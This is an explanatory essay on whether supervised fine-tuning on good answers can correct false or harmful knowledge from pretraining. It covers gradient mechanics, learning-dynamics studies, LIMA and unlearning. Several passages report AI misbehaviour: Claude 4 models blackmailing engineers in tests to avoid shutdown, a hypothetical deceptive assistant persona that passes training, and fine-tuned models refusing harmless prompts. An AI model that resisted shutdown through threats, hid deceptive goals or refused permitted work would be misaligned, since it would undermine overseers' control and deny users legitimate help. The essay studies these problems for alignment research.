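# Can supervised fine-tuning on good examples alone correct harmful or false knowledge from pretraining?

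## What the question asks and what would count as a correction

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using a huge amount of writing, much of it from the web. They then train it on far less material to make it a useful assistant. The web contains medical myths, instructions for making weapons, abuse, and many stories about computers that kill people, and the model learns from all of it. A common remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers pair prompts with good answers and train the model to produce those answers. Some researchers think that enough good examples will correct nearly anything, while others think the model must also see bad answers marked as bad. They disagree partly because they mean different things by "correct".

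### The stages of training

Models read and write in tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In an example from *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a model given the words "The study found that" might put 8% on "participants", 6% on "women", 5% on "men" and 3% on "students", with smaller amounts spread over thousands of other tokens. To write, the model picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and predicts again.

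The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the model picks "participants" at 8% and then gives "who" a probability of 50%. The pair has a probability of 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04. Multiply a few hundred such numbers and the result is too small to handle, so researchers take logarithms and add them up instead. The natural logarithm of 0.08 is about −2.53 and that of 0.5 is about −0.69. Their sum, −3.22, is the log-probability of the pair. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the likelier the text. The standard formula, which *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) also uses, does the same for an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens to a prompt $x$. Written out term by term, it is:

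$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \log p_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \log p_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log p_\theta(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The first token of the answer is $y_1$, the second is $y_2$, and so on. Each term depends on the prompt and the tokens already written.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts each next token of real text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. This stage usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to *Lecture 1* of Lambert's course on the later stages of training. The objective doesn't distinguish true text from false, so the model learns to predict pages that repeat a myth as well as pages that debunk it.

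Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) reproduces a well-known failure from early work with GPT. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model replied with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old, which is a reasonable continuation of the prompt.

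SFT keeps the pretraining objective but applies it to demonstrations, each a prompt with a good answer, so training raises the log-probability of that answer. The demonstration sets are tiny next to the pretraining corpus. Lambert gives figures of about ten thousand examples for OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 and about a million for the open model Tülu 3 in 2024.

The last stage trains on preferences or rewards. A person or another model compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one as chosen and the other as rejected. In an example that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public dataset, the prompt asks whether garlic, supposedly a great natural antibiotic, helps with colds. The chosen answer says it can help and warns about the smell. The rejected answer agrees that garlic might be one of the best natural antibiotics. Developers can use these pairs to train a separate reward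 model that scores new answers, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score highly. They can also train the language model directly on the pairs, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO). For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer and supply the reward.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that moving from SFT to preference training changes the unit of supervision from a curated answer to a ranking. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds a difference that is central to the dispute: preference training also shows the model what kinds of response to avoid, while SFT on good answers is positive-only training and never does.

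### Three kinds of bad content

Jurafsky and Martin list dangerous, false and toxic text among the harms that a pretrained model can produce. These need different repairs.

A model trained on enough pages claiming that swallowed chewing gum stays in the stomach for seven years may repeat the myth. We can call this a false belief if "belief" means only what the model asserts and reasons from. A false belief has an obvious correction because a true statement can replace it. The model still needs to know about the myth to explain to a worried parent why it is wrong, but it must stop treating the claim and its implications as true. If a model denies the myth when asked directly but recommends a scan for a child who swallowed gum last spring, it still holds the false belief.

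Invented facts, such as a made-up court case, are a different problem from myths, which have sources in the training data. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* that a confident fabrication comes from tangled associations in the weights, not from any particular training document.

Harmful knowledge, such as a working recipe for a nerve agent, is dangerous because it is true, so there is no better fact to substitute. Developers can teach the model to refuse, or they can try to remove the knowledge. Either way, someone must decide exactly which knowledge to target, and Yoon, Jun and No (2026) show in *Position* why this is difficult. "Forget bomb-making" might cover only step-by-step instructions, or a good deal of ordinary chemistry. How deep the correction must go depends on who might try to extract the knowledge. For copyrighted text, Shankar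 and colleagues consider it enough, in standard conditions, to stop the model from reproducing the passage. For hazardous knowledge they require true forgetting, since a determined attacker may have access to the weights.

A harmful disposition is a tendency to act or speak badly. Toxic language is a familiar example, and a less familiar one is conduct that a model copies from writing about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) use the term "alignment prior" for the range of good and bad behaviours that a base model draws on when a prompt casts it as a character, such as an AI assistant. If the AIs in the training text mostly scheme, the model is likely to continue such a prompt with scheming. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic offer this as the main explanation for why the company's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed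 engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid a shutdown. They think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, and that it had most likely learned from science fiction how an AI behaves in one.

Correcting a disposition means changing what the model does across an open-ended range of situations, most of which no training set will contain. Deleting the related knowledge is the wrong remedy, because a model needs information about blackmail or insults to recognise them. There is also no single false sentence to replace.

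### Four tests of a correction

Research on unlearning, the attempt to make trained models forget, has a useful distinction for all this. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of that field, divide its methods by what they intend. Some aim to eliminate the model's internal knowledge. Others accept that the model may still encode the content and restrict what comes out. The same division works for results, with two intermediate steps:

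1. The model answers well on ordinary prompts, of the sort its training covered.
2. It answers well on unfamiliar prompts, such as new wordings, other languages, or situations unlike anything in the fine-tuning data.
3. It still does so after further training for some other purpose.
4. Nobody can recover the old content from the weights at low cost.

Passing the first test counts as suppression, which means the model now rarely produces the unwanted output but may still contain whatever caused it. Passing the fourth counts as removal of that cause.

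Passing the first test is easy to mistake for passing the fourth. Yoon and colleagues criticize benchmarks for often counting a model as having forgotten something once it fails to give the reference answer. A model that refuses every question would score well on such a benchmark. The second test matters because, as Kutasov and colleagues warn, training on scenarios close to the evaluation can suppress bad conduct there without improving it elsewhere. This gives the developer a good score but makes the evaluation less useful. The third test matters because training usually continues after the safety work is done, and anyone who downloads a model can train it further. Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment elasticity" for a tendency of models to revert to the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

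Removal has a strict definition too. Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the part to forget. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for a procedure whose result is close to a model retrained from scratch on everything except $F$:

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\, \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

$\Theta'$ is the updated model and $\Theta_R$ the retrained one. $\mathcal{L}$ is the distribution of models that a partly random training process produces, $\mathrm{Dist}$ is some measure of distance, and $\tau$ is the tolerance. This standard is exact but fits the present question only loosely. A model that never saw $F$ might still work out the content from other documents, so an updated model that matches it might know the content too. For a popular myth, it is also hard to say what $F$ would be. Presumably it would include every page that repeats the claim,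 but the pages that debunk the claim repeat it as well. Whether the content can be recovered with little effort is a cruder but more practical criterion. Shankar and colleagues also describe a condition between suppression and true forgetting, in which the internal traces are weaker but still present.

Which tests matter most depends on the kind of content. The model should get the facts about chewing gum right in every conversation, including after its next update, but hardly anyone would worry that an attacker with the weights could restore the myth. The fourth test is decisive for the nerve agent, while the second matters most for a disposition. A model can also pass the last test and still fail the first, because if it has lost a falsehood and learned nothing in its place, it may make something up.

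### The two claims

One side holds that good examples are enough, and that when supervised fine-tuning fails, the examples were too few, too alike or too shallow. Its best argument is that pretraining taught the model both false and harmful knowledge without ever marking a text as wrong, so training on good examples ought to be able to teach the truth the same way. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, supports part of this argument by pointing out that fine-tuning changes the same weights that encode the model's knowledge, rather than adding a detachable filter over a neutral core. This side also argues that a good example is more informative than a rejected answer, because it shows the model what to produce, while a rejected answer rules out only one of countless possible responses.

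Kutasov and colleagues call data quality and diversity crucial, and they also write that demonstrations of desired behaviour are often insufficient. That mostly doesn't count against training on good examples alone, because their preferred remedies include richer positive material, such as answers that explain why one action is better than another and stories about AIs that behave admirably. None of this material requires marking an answer as bad.

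"Good examples alone" can include answers that name a myth and refute it. It can also include rejection sampling, in which developers have the model write several answers, score them and fine-tune on the best. This still counts as positive-only because, although the bad answers are scored, the model is never trained against them.

The opposing claim is that demonstrations only select among what the model already holds. This is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining. If that is right, the myth, the recipe and the villain all remain available to any prompt that differs enough from the demonstrations. On this view, training must therefore mark errors as errors. Goldberg (2023) argues from learning theory that a learner who sees only correct examples depends entirely on the teacher's choice of them, and can keep a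 wrong hypothesis if a negligent teacher leaves out the important cases. A learner who can propose answers and be told when they are wrong is much harder to mislead. Goldberg adds that good examples can do harm, because demonstrating an answer the model does not know teaches it to answer other questions without knowing. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further and treats negative constraints as structurally superior to preferences, because constraints are discrete and finite while preferences are inexhaustible.

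*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes the hardest case for good examples. At the start of fine-tuning, a model might settle on either of two interpretations of the AI assistant's role, one sincerely well-behaved and one deceptive. Both give the same answers throughout training, so training cannot correct a wrong choice. The same problem applies to marking bad answers, the approach this case seems to support, because the deceptive version never gives a bad answer in training. Someone would have to guess what one would look like and write it by hand.

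The second claim also has a gap. Even if demonstrations leave the old content in the weights, marking errors would not necessarily remove it, because lowering the probability of a bad answer, like demonstrations, may only select among outputs.

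## What training on a right answer does to the wrong ones

Supervised fine-tuning never labels an answer as bad, but it does make some bad answers less likely. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so raising one lowers others. The loss determines which answers become less likely on the training prompts. On other prompts, the effect depends on what the model treats as similar, and a correct demonstration can even make a falsehood more likely.

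### The penalty inside the loss

A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. In SFT it is the negative log-probability of the demonstrated answer. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, write it for a prompt $x$ and a demonstrated answer $y^+$ of $L$ tokens as:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \pi(y^+_l \mid x, y^+_{<l})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability, and $y^+_{<l}$ is the demonstrated tokens before position $l$. The loss is zero if the model gives the answer a probability of 1, and about 1.20 if the probability is 0.30. Only the demonstrated tokens appear in the formula, but training on them also affects the other tokens.

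The others come in through the softmax, the function that turns the model's raw scores into probabilities. The model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the softmax sets $\pi_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Call the demonstrated token $k$. At one position the loss is then:

$$-\log \pi_k = -z_k + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The second term contains every score. Differentiating gives:

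$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = \pi_k - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = \pi_i \quad \text{for every other token } i$$

Training moves each token's score in the direction opposite to the loss's derivative with respect to it. The demonstrated token's score rises in proportion to $1 - \pi_k$, where $\pi_k$ is the probability the model currently gives that token. Every other token's score falls in proportion to its own probability. Training therefore penalizes wrong answers, most heavily the ones the model was most likely to give. But the penalty applies directly only at that position in the response, after that exact prompt and those exact preceding words.

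### A myth at two prompts

Suppose a prompt asks how long swallowed chewing gum stays in the stomach, and the model gives the seven-year myth a probability of 0.60, the truth 0.30 and anything else 0.10. To simplify the arithmetic, this example treats each of these as a single token and assumes that training changes the scores directly. In reality, training changes the model's weights, which determine the scores.

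One training step of size one on the truth raises its score by 0.70 and lowers the myth's by 0.60 and the rest's by 0.10. After the softmax, the truth has a probability of 0.59, the myth 0.32 and the rest 0.09. The myth loses nearly half its probability even though nothing in the training step labeled it as wrong.

Rare answers lose much less probability. If the model already gives a good answer 90% of the time and a dangerous one 0.01% of the time, the same step lowers the dangerous answer's probability by only about 8%. Later steps do even less, because the gradient shrinks as the good answer's probability approaches 100%. SFT is therefore much better at displacing a model's usual answers than at eliminating rare ones.

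Suppose a parent asks a related question that is not in the training set, such as whether a child who swallowed gum last spring needs a scan. The model assigns a probability of 0.30 to an answer based on the myth, 0.15 to one based on the truth, and 0.55 to everything else, such as a vague remark or a change of subject. The effect of training on these probabilities depends on what the model learned from the demonstration. If it learned to prefer the truth to the myth, the score changes carry over, perhaps at half strength. If it learned only to answer in the same manner, with a short, confident statement about digestion, the scores of the myth and the truth might both rise, say by one each.

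| | Myth | Truth | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prompt, before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Trained prompt, after one step | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Related prompt, before | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Related prompt, if half the change carries over | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Related prompt, if only the manner carries over | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

In the last row, the myth has become more likely even though every demonstration was true. The truth has also become more likely, but the myth is still exactly twice as likely as the truth. One training step on one demonstration would not shift the manner this far, because 90% of the model's answers to the trained prompt already had it. But a fine-tuning set contains thousands of demonstrations, which cover different subjects and facts but nearly all share a manner, so their effects on the manner add up.

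Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give a general version of this. They let $S$ be the probability that the model's answer falls in some set of good answers, and work out how a small change in the scores affects it. For an answer of one token their result reduces to:

$$\Delta S \approx S(1-S)\,\big(\overline{\Delta z}_{\text{good}} - \overline{\Delta z}_{\text{bad}}\big)$$

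The two barred terms are the average score changes for good answers and for bad answers, giving more weight to more likely answers. If an update raises both averages equally, $S$ doesn't change. For SFT, the paper shows that how much the demonstrations can raise $S$ depends on how well they align with the difference between the model's good and bad answers.

Whether training helped also depends on which answers someone decides to count as good. The last row of the gum example shows an improvement from 0.15 to 0.23 if only the truth counts, but a decline from 0.70 to 0.54 if anything except the myth does. A benchmark that counts correct answers and one that counts falsehoods could therefore give opposite results for the same training run.

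### The ORPO pilot study

In practice, training on right answers sometimes makes wrong ones more likely too. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small model, on only the chosen replies from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of dialogues with chosen and rejected replies. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected replies rose together, and the rejected replies sometimes ended up more likely. They used this result to motivate a training method that adds a penalty on rejected replies to the SFT loss.

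Their explanation is that cross-entropy, the general name for this kind of loss, has no mechanism to penalize rejected replies, because the formula multiplies the terms for all other tokens by zero. The formula does do this, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The softmax still includes the other tokens' scores, so the gradient pushes them down.

A better explanation is that training directly penalizes a rejected reply only where it first departs from the chosen one. Suppose the chosen reply begins "I can't help with that" and the rejected one begins "Sure, here is how". Training on the chosen reply directly lowers the probability of "Sure" as the first token. It puts no direct pressure on the rest of the rejected reply, because those tokens follow "Sure", an opening that the demonstration doesn't contain. Their probabilities can change only through their similarity to text the model did train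 on, and they are similar, since both are fluent English in the voice of an assistant. A long rejected reply can therefore get one small direct penalty near its start and an indirect boost at nearly every later token. Hong and colleagues make part of this point when they note that the loss guides the model towards the domain of dialogue.

The pilot study is also weak evidence about harmful content, because many rejected replies in such datasets are reasonable and merely less preferred. Training a raw text predictor to hold a conversation could make those replies more likely without doing the same for dangerous or false answers.

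### How one update changes other answers

Ren and Sutherland supply the theory that the ORPO study lacks. They ask how a single training step on one prompt, $x_u$, changes the model's answers to another prompt, $x_o$. For small steps the change is approximately a product of three factors and the step size $\eta$:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\; \mathcal{A}(x_o)\; \mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\; \mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u)$$

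The rightmost term, $\mathcal{G}$, is the gradient derived above, which is the model's prediction at the trained prompt minus the demonstrated answer. It sets the direction and strength of the push, and it shrinks as the model learns the answer.

$\mathcal{K}$ measures how similarly the two prompts rely on the model's weights. This similarity determines how much a weight update that changes the scores at $x_u$ also changes the scores at $x_o$. $\mathcal{K}$ is the product of the two sets of gradients with respect to the weights, known as the empirical neural tangent kernel. When it is near zero, the update barely changes the scores at $x_o$. It has an entry for every pair of tokens, so a push towards one answer at $x_u$ can become a push towards a different answer at $x_o$. This is how "answer in this manner" could raise the score of the myth along with that of the truth. Ren and Sutherland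 illustrate $\mathcal{K}$ with handwritten digits. Training a network on an image of a 4 also raises the probability it gives to "4" for an image of a 9, because the two look alike.

$\mathcal{A}$ keeps the probabilities adding up to one. It takes each answer's score change and subtracts the average change across all answers, weighted by their current probabilities. An answer becomes more likely only if its score rises by more than that average. In the last row of the table, the scores of the myth and the truth each rise by one, and the other scores don't change. The average rise is 0.45, so the myth and the truth both become more likely and every other answer becomes less likely.

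When an answer has many tokens, the effects at each position add up, and the similarity depends on the wording of the answers as well as the prompts. The analysis assumes that the pattern of similarities stays roughly stable during training. Ren and Sutherland checked this assumption on the digits and, less directly, on language models.

To test the theory, they fine-tuned several small language models (0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters) on chosen answers from two preference datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. Each training set had 5,000 prompts. For 500 of those prompts, they regularly measured the log-probability of the chosen answer and of about a dozen other texts.

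The probability of the chosen answer rose throughout training. The probabilities of the rejected answer, rephrasings of the chosen answer, and even an unrelated English sentence rose slightly at first and then fell. Scrambled words became less likely from the start. The early rise matches what Hong and colleagues saw, but the later fall counts against their explanation, because rejected answers should not become less likely if nothing penalizes them.

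Ren and Sutherland attribute the turn to the shrinking of $\mathcal{G}$. As the model learns the chosen answer, the pull on similar texts weakens until the pressure from the probabilities having to sum to one outweighs it. This explanation is incomplete, because $\mathcal{G}$ drives both effects in their formula, so if it only shrank, both would shrink together. Its direction, or one of the other factors, must also change. Perhaps the model first learns what the demonstrations have in common and then the particular wording of each, which competes with every other wording for probability. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar order in models trained on a mixture of known and unknown facts. The models learned the question-and-answer format within the first one or two passes through the training data and the new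 facts afterwards.

The log-probability of ChatGPT's paraphrase of the chosen answer also ended up falling, even though the model was trained on that answer and the paraphrase kept its meaning. So a falling log-probability for one rejected answer doesn't show that training has suppressed the answer's content. Rephrasings of the chosen answer did fall more slowly than the model's own original answer, while rephrasings of the rejected answer did not. When Ren and Sutherland trained on the rejected answers instead, this pattern reversed. The effect of training therefore carries over to other wordings of the same content, but weakly.

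Style seems to carry over more easily. By the models' own measure of similarity, texts written by ChatGPT were all close to one another, however different their meanings. Ren and Sutherland also found that the models usually assigned higher probability to rewrites that kept an answer's form but changed its meaning than to rewrites that kept its meaning but changed its form. They take this as a sign that SFT may be more sensitive to format than to meaning. It is only a hint, because one text can be more probable than another before training starts.

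In their most surprising result, Ren and Sutherland took the chosen answer to one training prompt and measured its probability after a different training prompt. That probability kept rising, more slowly than the right answer's but without the later fall, although the model never saw the two together. It rises both because the answer resembles the right one and because the model is trained to give that answer to its own prompt. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may explain a kind of hallucination in which the model answers one question with facts or phrases from another.

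Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), extends this work and connects the effect to a coding mistake. A model asked to compute an F1 score, a measure of a classifier's accuracy, imported a function called "fscore" from the scikit-learn library. The library has no such function, but people use the word in forum posts about it. Ren expects the effect to be strongest when two prompts concern similar topics. He presents all this as a hypothesis. The experiments measured rising log-probabilities, not how often the models made such mistakes in their own answers.

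### When the correction spreads, and when it spreads too far

Kaplan and colleagues tested more directly how training on some prompts affects answers to others. They taught Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model, that invented places lie in real countries, then tested it on facts about real places that it had known before. Some invented names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random codes. After training on 10,000 new facts, accuracy on the old facts had dropped from its peak by 10.3 percentage points with realistic names and 2.1 points with codes. With a million new facts, the drop was 39 points with realistic names, while the drop with codes never exceeded 4 points.

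Two sets of names with some parts replaced by code fell in between, with losses of 7.2 and 3.8 points. The more closely the model's internal representations of a set resembled those of real cities before fine-tuning, the larger the loss. In the paper's example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece, which is correct within the exercise, also pushes the model towards the false answer that Milan is in Greece.

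They explain this with a simplified model of memory, in which each fact links an internal representation of its subject to an answer. A training step changes the score of an answer $y$ for some other subject $h$ by:

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \rho$$

Here $u_a$ is the direction in the network for the new answer, $\bar{u}$ is the average direction of the answers the model had predicted, $u_y$ is the direction for $y$, and $\rho$ measures the overlap between the two subjects. The minus sign helps training on good examples alone. If the model had predicted the myth, the myth makes up much of $\bar{u}$, so training on the truth lowers the myth at overlapping prompts too. This is the favourable row in the gum table. The direct penalty is local, but the indirect effect on neighbouring prompts can lower the myth as well as raise the truth.

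Training on a right answer at one prompt can spread that answer to another, which helps only if the answer is right for both. Two questions about swallowed gum depend on the same fact, so spreading the answer corrects both, but Milan and Bergadena are in different countries, so spreading the answer for one to the other makes the model wrong about the second.

Refusals spread in the same way. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three open models on 20,000 ordinary demonstrations and 1,000 refusals of toxic prompts. The two larger models then refused more than 90% of toxic test prompts, and the smallest more than 75%. Developers want this kind of spreading, since nobody could list every toxic request. But the models also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. The smallest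 model's probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% during part of training.

Lu and colleagues also estimated the similarity factor $\mathcal{K}$ during training, using 25 toxic prompts and 25 harmless look-alikes. The two kinds were similar from the start, and SFT hardly changed that. Refusals therefore spread to the harmless prompts because the model already represented the two kinds similarly, and SFT did not teach it to tell them apart. Adding an earlier training stage to separate the model's internal representations of the two kinds reduced the unnecessary refusals. That stage requires prompts labeled as toxic or harmless, but nobody has to write or label bad answers.

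### If good examples covered every prompt

Good examples would certainly be enough to fix the model's output if the model fit them perfectly. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) points out that the SFT loss approaches zero only if the model's probability for the preferred answer approaches one. The probabilities of all other answers then approach zero, including those that appear nowhere in the dataset. In the paper's example, there are three possible answers and the data compare only the first two. A model that fits the data perfectly gives the first answer a probability of one and the third a probability of zero, even though nobody labeled the third one bad.

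Most prompts have more than one good answer, but the argument survives. Let $q$ be the distribution of good answers to a prompt. The average loss is then:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$$

$H(q)$ is a constant that reflects how varied the good answers are. $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$ measures how far the model's distribution is from $q$, and it is zero only when the two match. A bad answer has no probability under $q$, so a model that fits $q$ perfectly never gives it. If the model fit perfectly at every prompt, nobody could get the myth, the recipe or the insult out of it by asking. This would guarantee that the knowledge is suppressed, but not that it is removed, because the loss depends only on what the model outputs.

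Nobody can write demonstrations for every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but the sensible ones still vastly outnumber the million or so demonstrations in a set like Tülu 3's. Every teacher is therefore, to some extent, like Goldberg's negligent teacher, who leaves out the important cases.

The dispute is therefore about how well fine-tuning generalises to prompts the training set doesn't cover. Supporters of good examples alone expect that, if the examples are varied enough, the model will also prefer truth to myth on those prompts. Opponents expect that the model will mostly learn the examples' style, leaving the myth as likely as before relative to the truth, or more likely overall. The SFT loss is compatible with both outcomes because it depends only on what the model does on training prompts.

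## The argument that demonstrations only bring out existing knowledge

People who expect a model to learn mainly the style of its demonstrations often also argue that fine-tuning on good answers adds almost nothing and only brings out what the model acquired in pretraining. They conclude that good answers can't correct what pretraining got wrong. Researchers have since found that demonstrations add remarkably little for many tasks, but it doesn't follow that they can't correct errors from pretraining.

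### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment teaches the model which formats to use when it talks to people. They reasoned that, if this is true, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant.

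"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on exactly 1,000 prompts with good answers, about 750,000 tokens in all. Three quarters came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. The researchers used no preference training.

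Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The figure was 65% against DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than a model trained from the same base on 52,000 examples. Adding only 30 dialogues to the training set greatly improved its longer conversations.

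The 43% includes ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4 in the other 57% of cases. A larger problem is that people who pick the answer they prefer may be rewarding style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of new problems and the maths copy 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, as the judge, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24% of the time. We therefore can't use a preference test like this to determine whether fine-tuning has corrected a model's false knowledge.

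Only 13 of LIMA's training examples paired a toxic or malicious prompt with an answer that refused at least part of the request and explained why. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worse when the malicious intent was only implied. This is a high rate of safe responses for 13 examples, but the test was small and the result did not carry over to other models.

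### How much of alignment is shallow

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure the shallow part. They took the base version of LLaMA 2 and trained only its output layer to imitate the next-token probabilities of the chat version. The output layer turns the network's internal state into scores for the next token. The earlier layers, which interpret the text and do any reasoning, stayed fixed. The table gives their results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

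| Version of LLaMA 2 7B | Maths problems solved | Toxicity score | Harmful answers | Answers both true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 0.77 | 66% | 34% |
| Base model with examples in the prompt | 4.9% | 0.00 | 7% | 41% |
| Base model trained on LIMA's examples | 5.8% | 0.86 | 84% | 42% |
| Base model with a new output layer | 14.0% | 0.00 | 0% | 66% |
| Chat model | 23.0% | 0.00 | 0% | 68% |

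With the new output layer, the model was as safe as the full chat model on these tests. For the 7B and 13B models combined, the layer produced 58% of the chat model's improvement in maths and 78% of its improvement in truthfulness. The model worked step by step like the chat model, but its arithmetic was not as good. On a question about a bakery bill, it set out the three costs correctly but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

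The two versions differed most in the first ten or so tokens of an answer, and the new layer removed nearly all of that difference. This fits the earlier point that refusals diverge from harmful answers in the opening words.

The safety result is a clear case of suppression. None of the base model's layers changed, so they still compute whatever they did before on the way to a harmful answer, and only the choice of words at the end is different. But this experiment doesn't show that good examples alone can produce the safe behaviour, because the chat model that served as teacher had gone through preference training, and the new layer learned from its full probabilities, including which tokens it rated unlikely.

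Training on LIMA's demonstrations made the model worse on both harm measures. The 13B model got slightly worse too. This is probably because nearly all of LIMA's examples show an assistant doing what someone asked, and the model learned to comply with harmful requests as well. Putting instructions and a few good examples in the prompt, without any training, worked far better. So the base model could already produce safe answers, but training on this set of demonstrations did not bring them out.

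The output layer of the 7B model has about 131 million weights, so "shallow" does not mean small here. There is also no obvious reason to equate shallow knowledge with whatever fits in that layer.

### What larger training sets add

If demonstrations only set the format, adding more should soon stop improving accuracy. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of maths, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Accuracy kept rising with the number of examples $D$, roughly in proportion to $D^{1/b}$, where $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task. Format errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling.

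This is evidence against the claim that a few examples are enough, but weaker evidence that the later examples taught something new. A model might need thousands of examples to reliably use an ability it already had in some form. Lambert takes this view in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, rejecting the word "superficial" but holding that training after pretraining extracts and amplifies valuable behaviours in the base model. The essay compares this to Formula 1 teams, which begin the season with a new chassis and engine but find most of their speed through smaller changes. Lambert accepts that fine-tuning can teach new skills, but thinks it is usually safer to assume that the model was exposed to them in pretraining.

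Facts from after pretraining are a better test, because the model can't have learned them during it. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3 8B's training data ended. For each event, they wrote a direct question and one that needed a further step. The direct question might be which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and the harder one who that artist's father is (Billy Ray Cyrus). They fine-tuned the model on the direct questions, with answers that stated the event.

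Accuracy on the harder questions, which were not in the training data, rose from 12% to 37%. For a copy first trained to answer in steps, it rose from 27% to 55%. These questions required combining a fact from fine-tuning with one from pretraining, so the model had learned more than a string of words. The copy trained to answer in steps could already answer 32% of the direct questions before it was trained on any of the news, probably because some events were guessable or because the pretraining data included some news from after the cutoff. Still, a gain of 25 or more points is hard to explain as the elicitation of existing knowledge.

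In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) writes that adding knowledge from a small collection of documents after pretraining is highly data-inefficient. Yang's remedy is to generate many varied texts from those documents and train on all of them.

### The shortest program that does the job

Much of this dispute came from the vagueness of "knowledge" and "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced both words with a length in bits. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at a score $\delta$ as the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches that score:

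$$C(T_\delta) = \min_{P}\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

A program that solves 90% of school maths problems from scratch would have to be very long, since it must understand English as well as arithmetic. Now let the program use a model's weights $\theta$ free of charge:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

$P_\theta$ is a program that can run the model. The difference between the two lengths measures how much information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that the first length is large and the second is small for many useful tasks.

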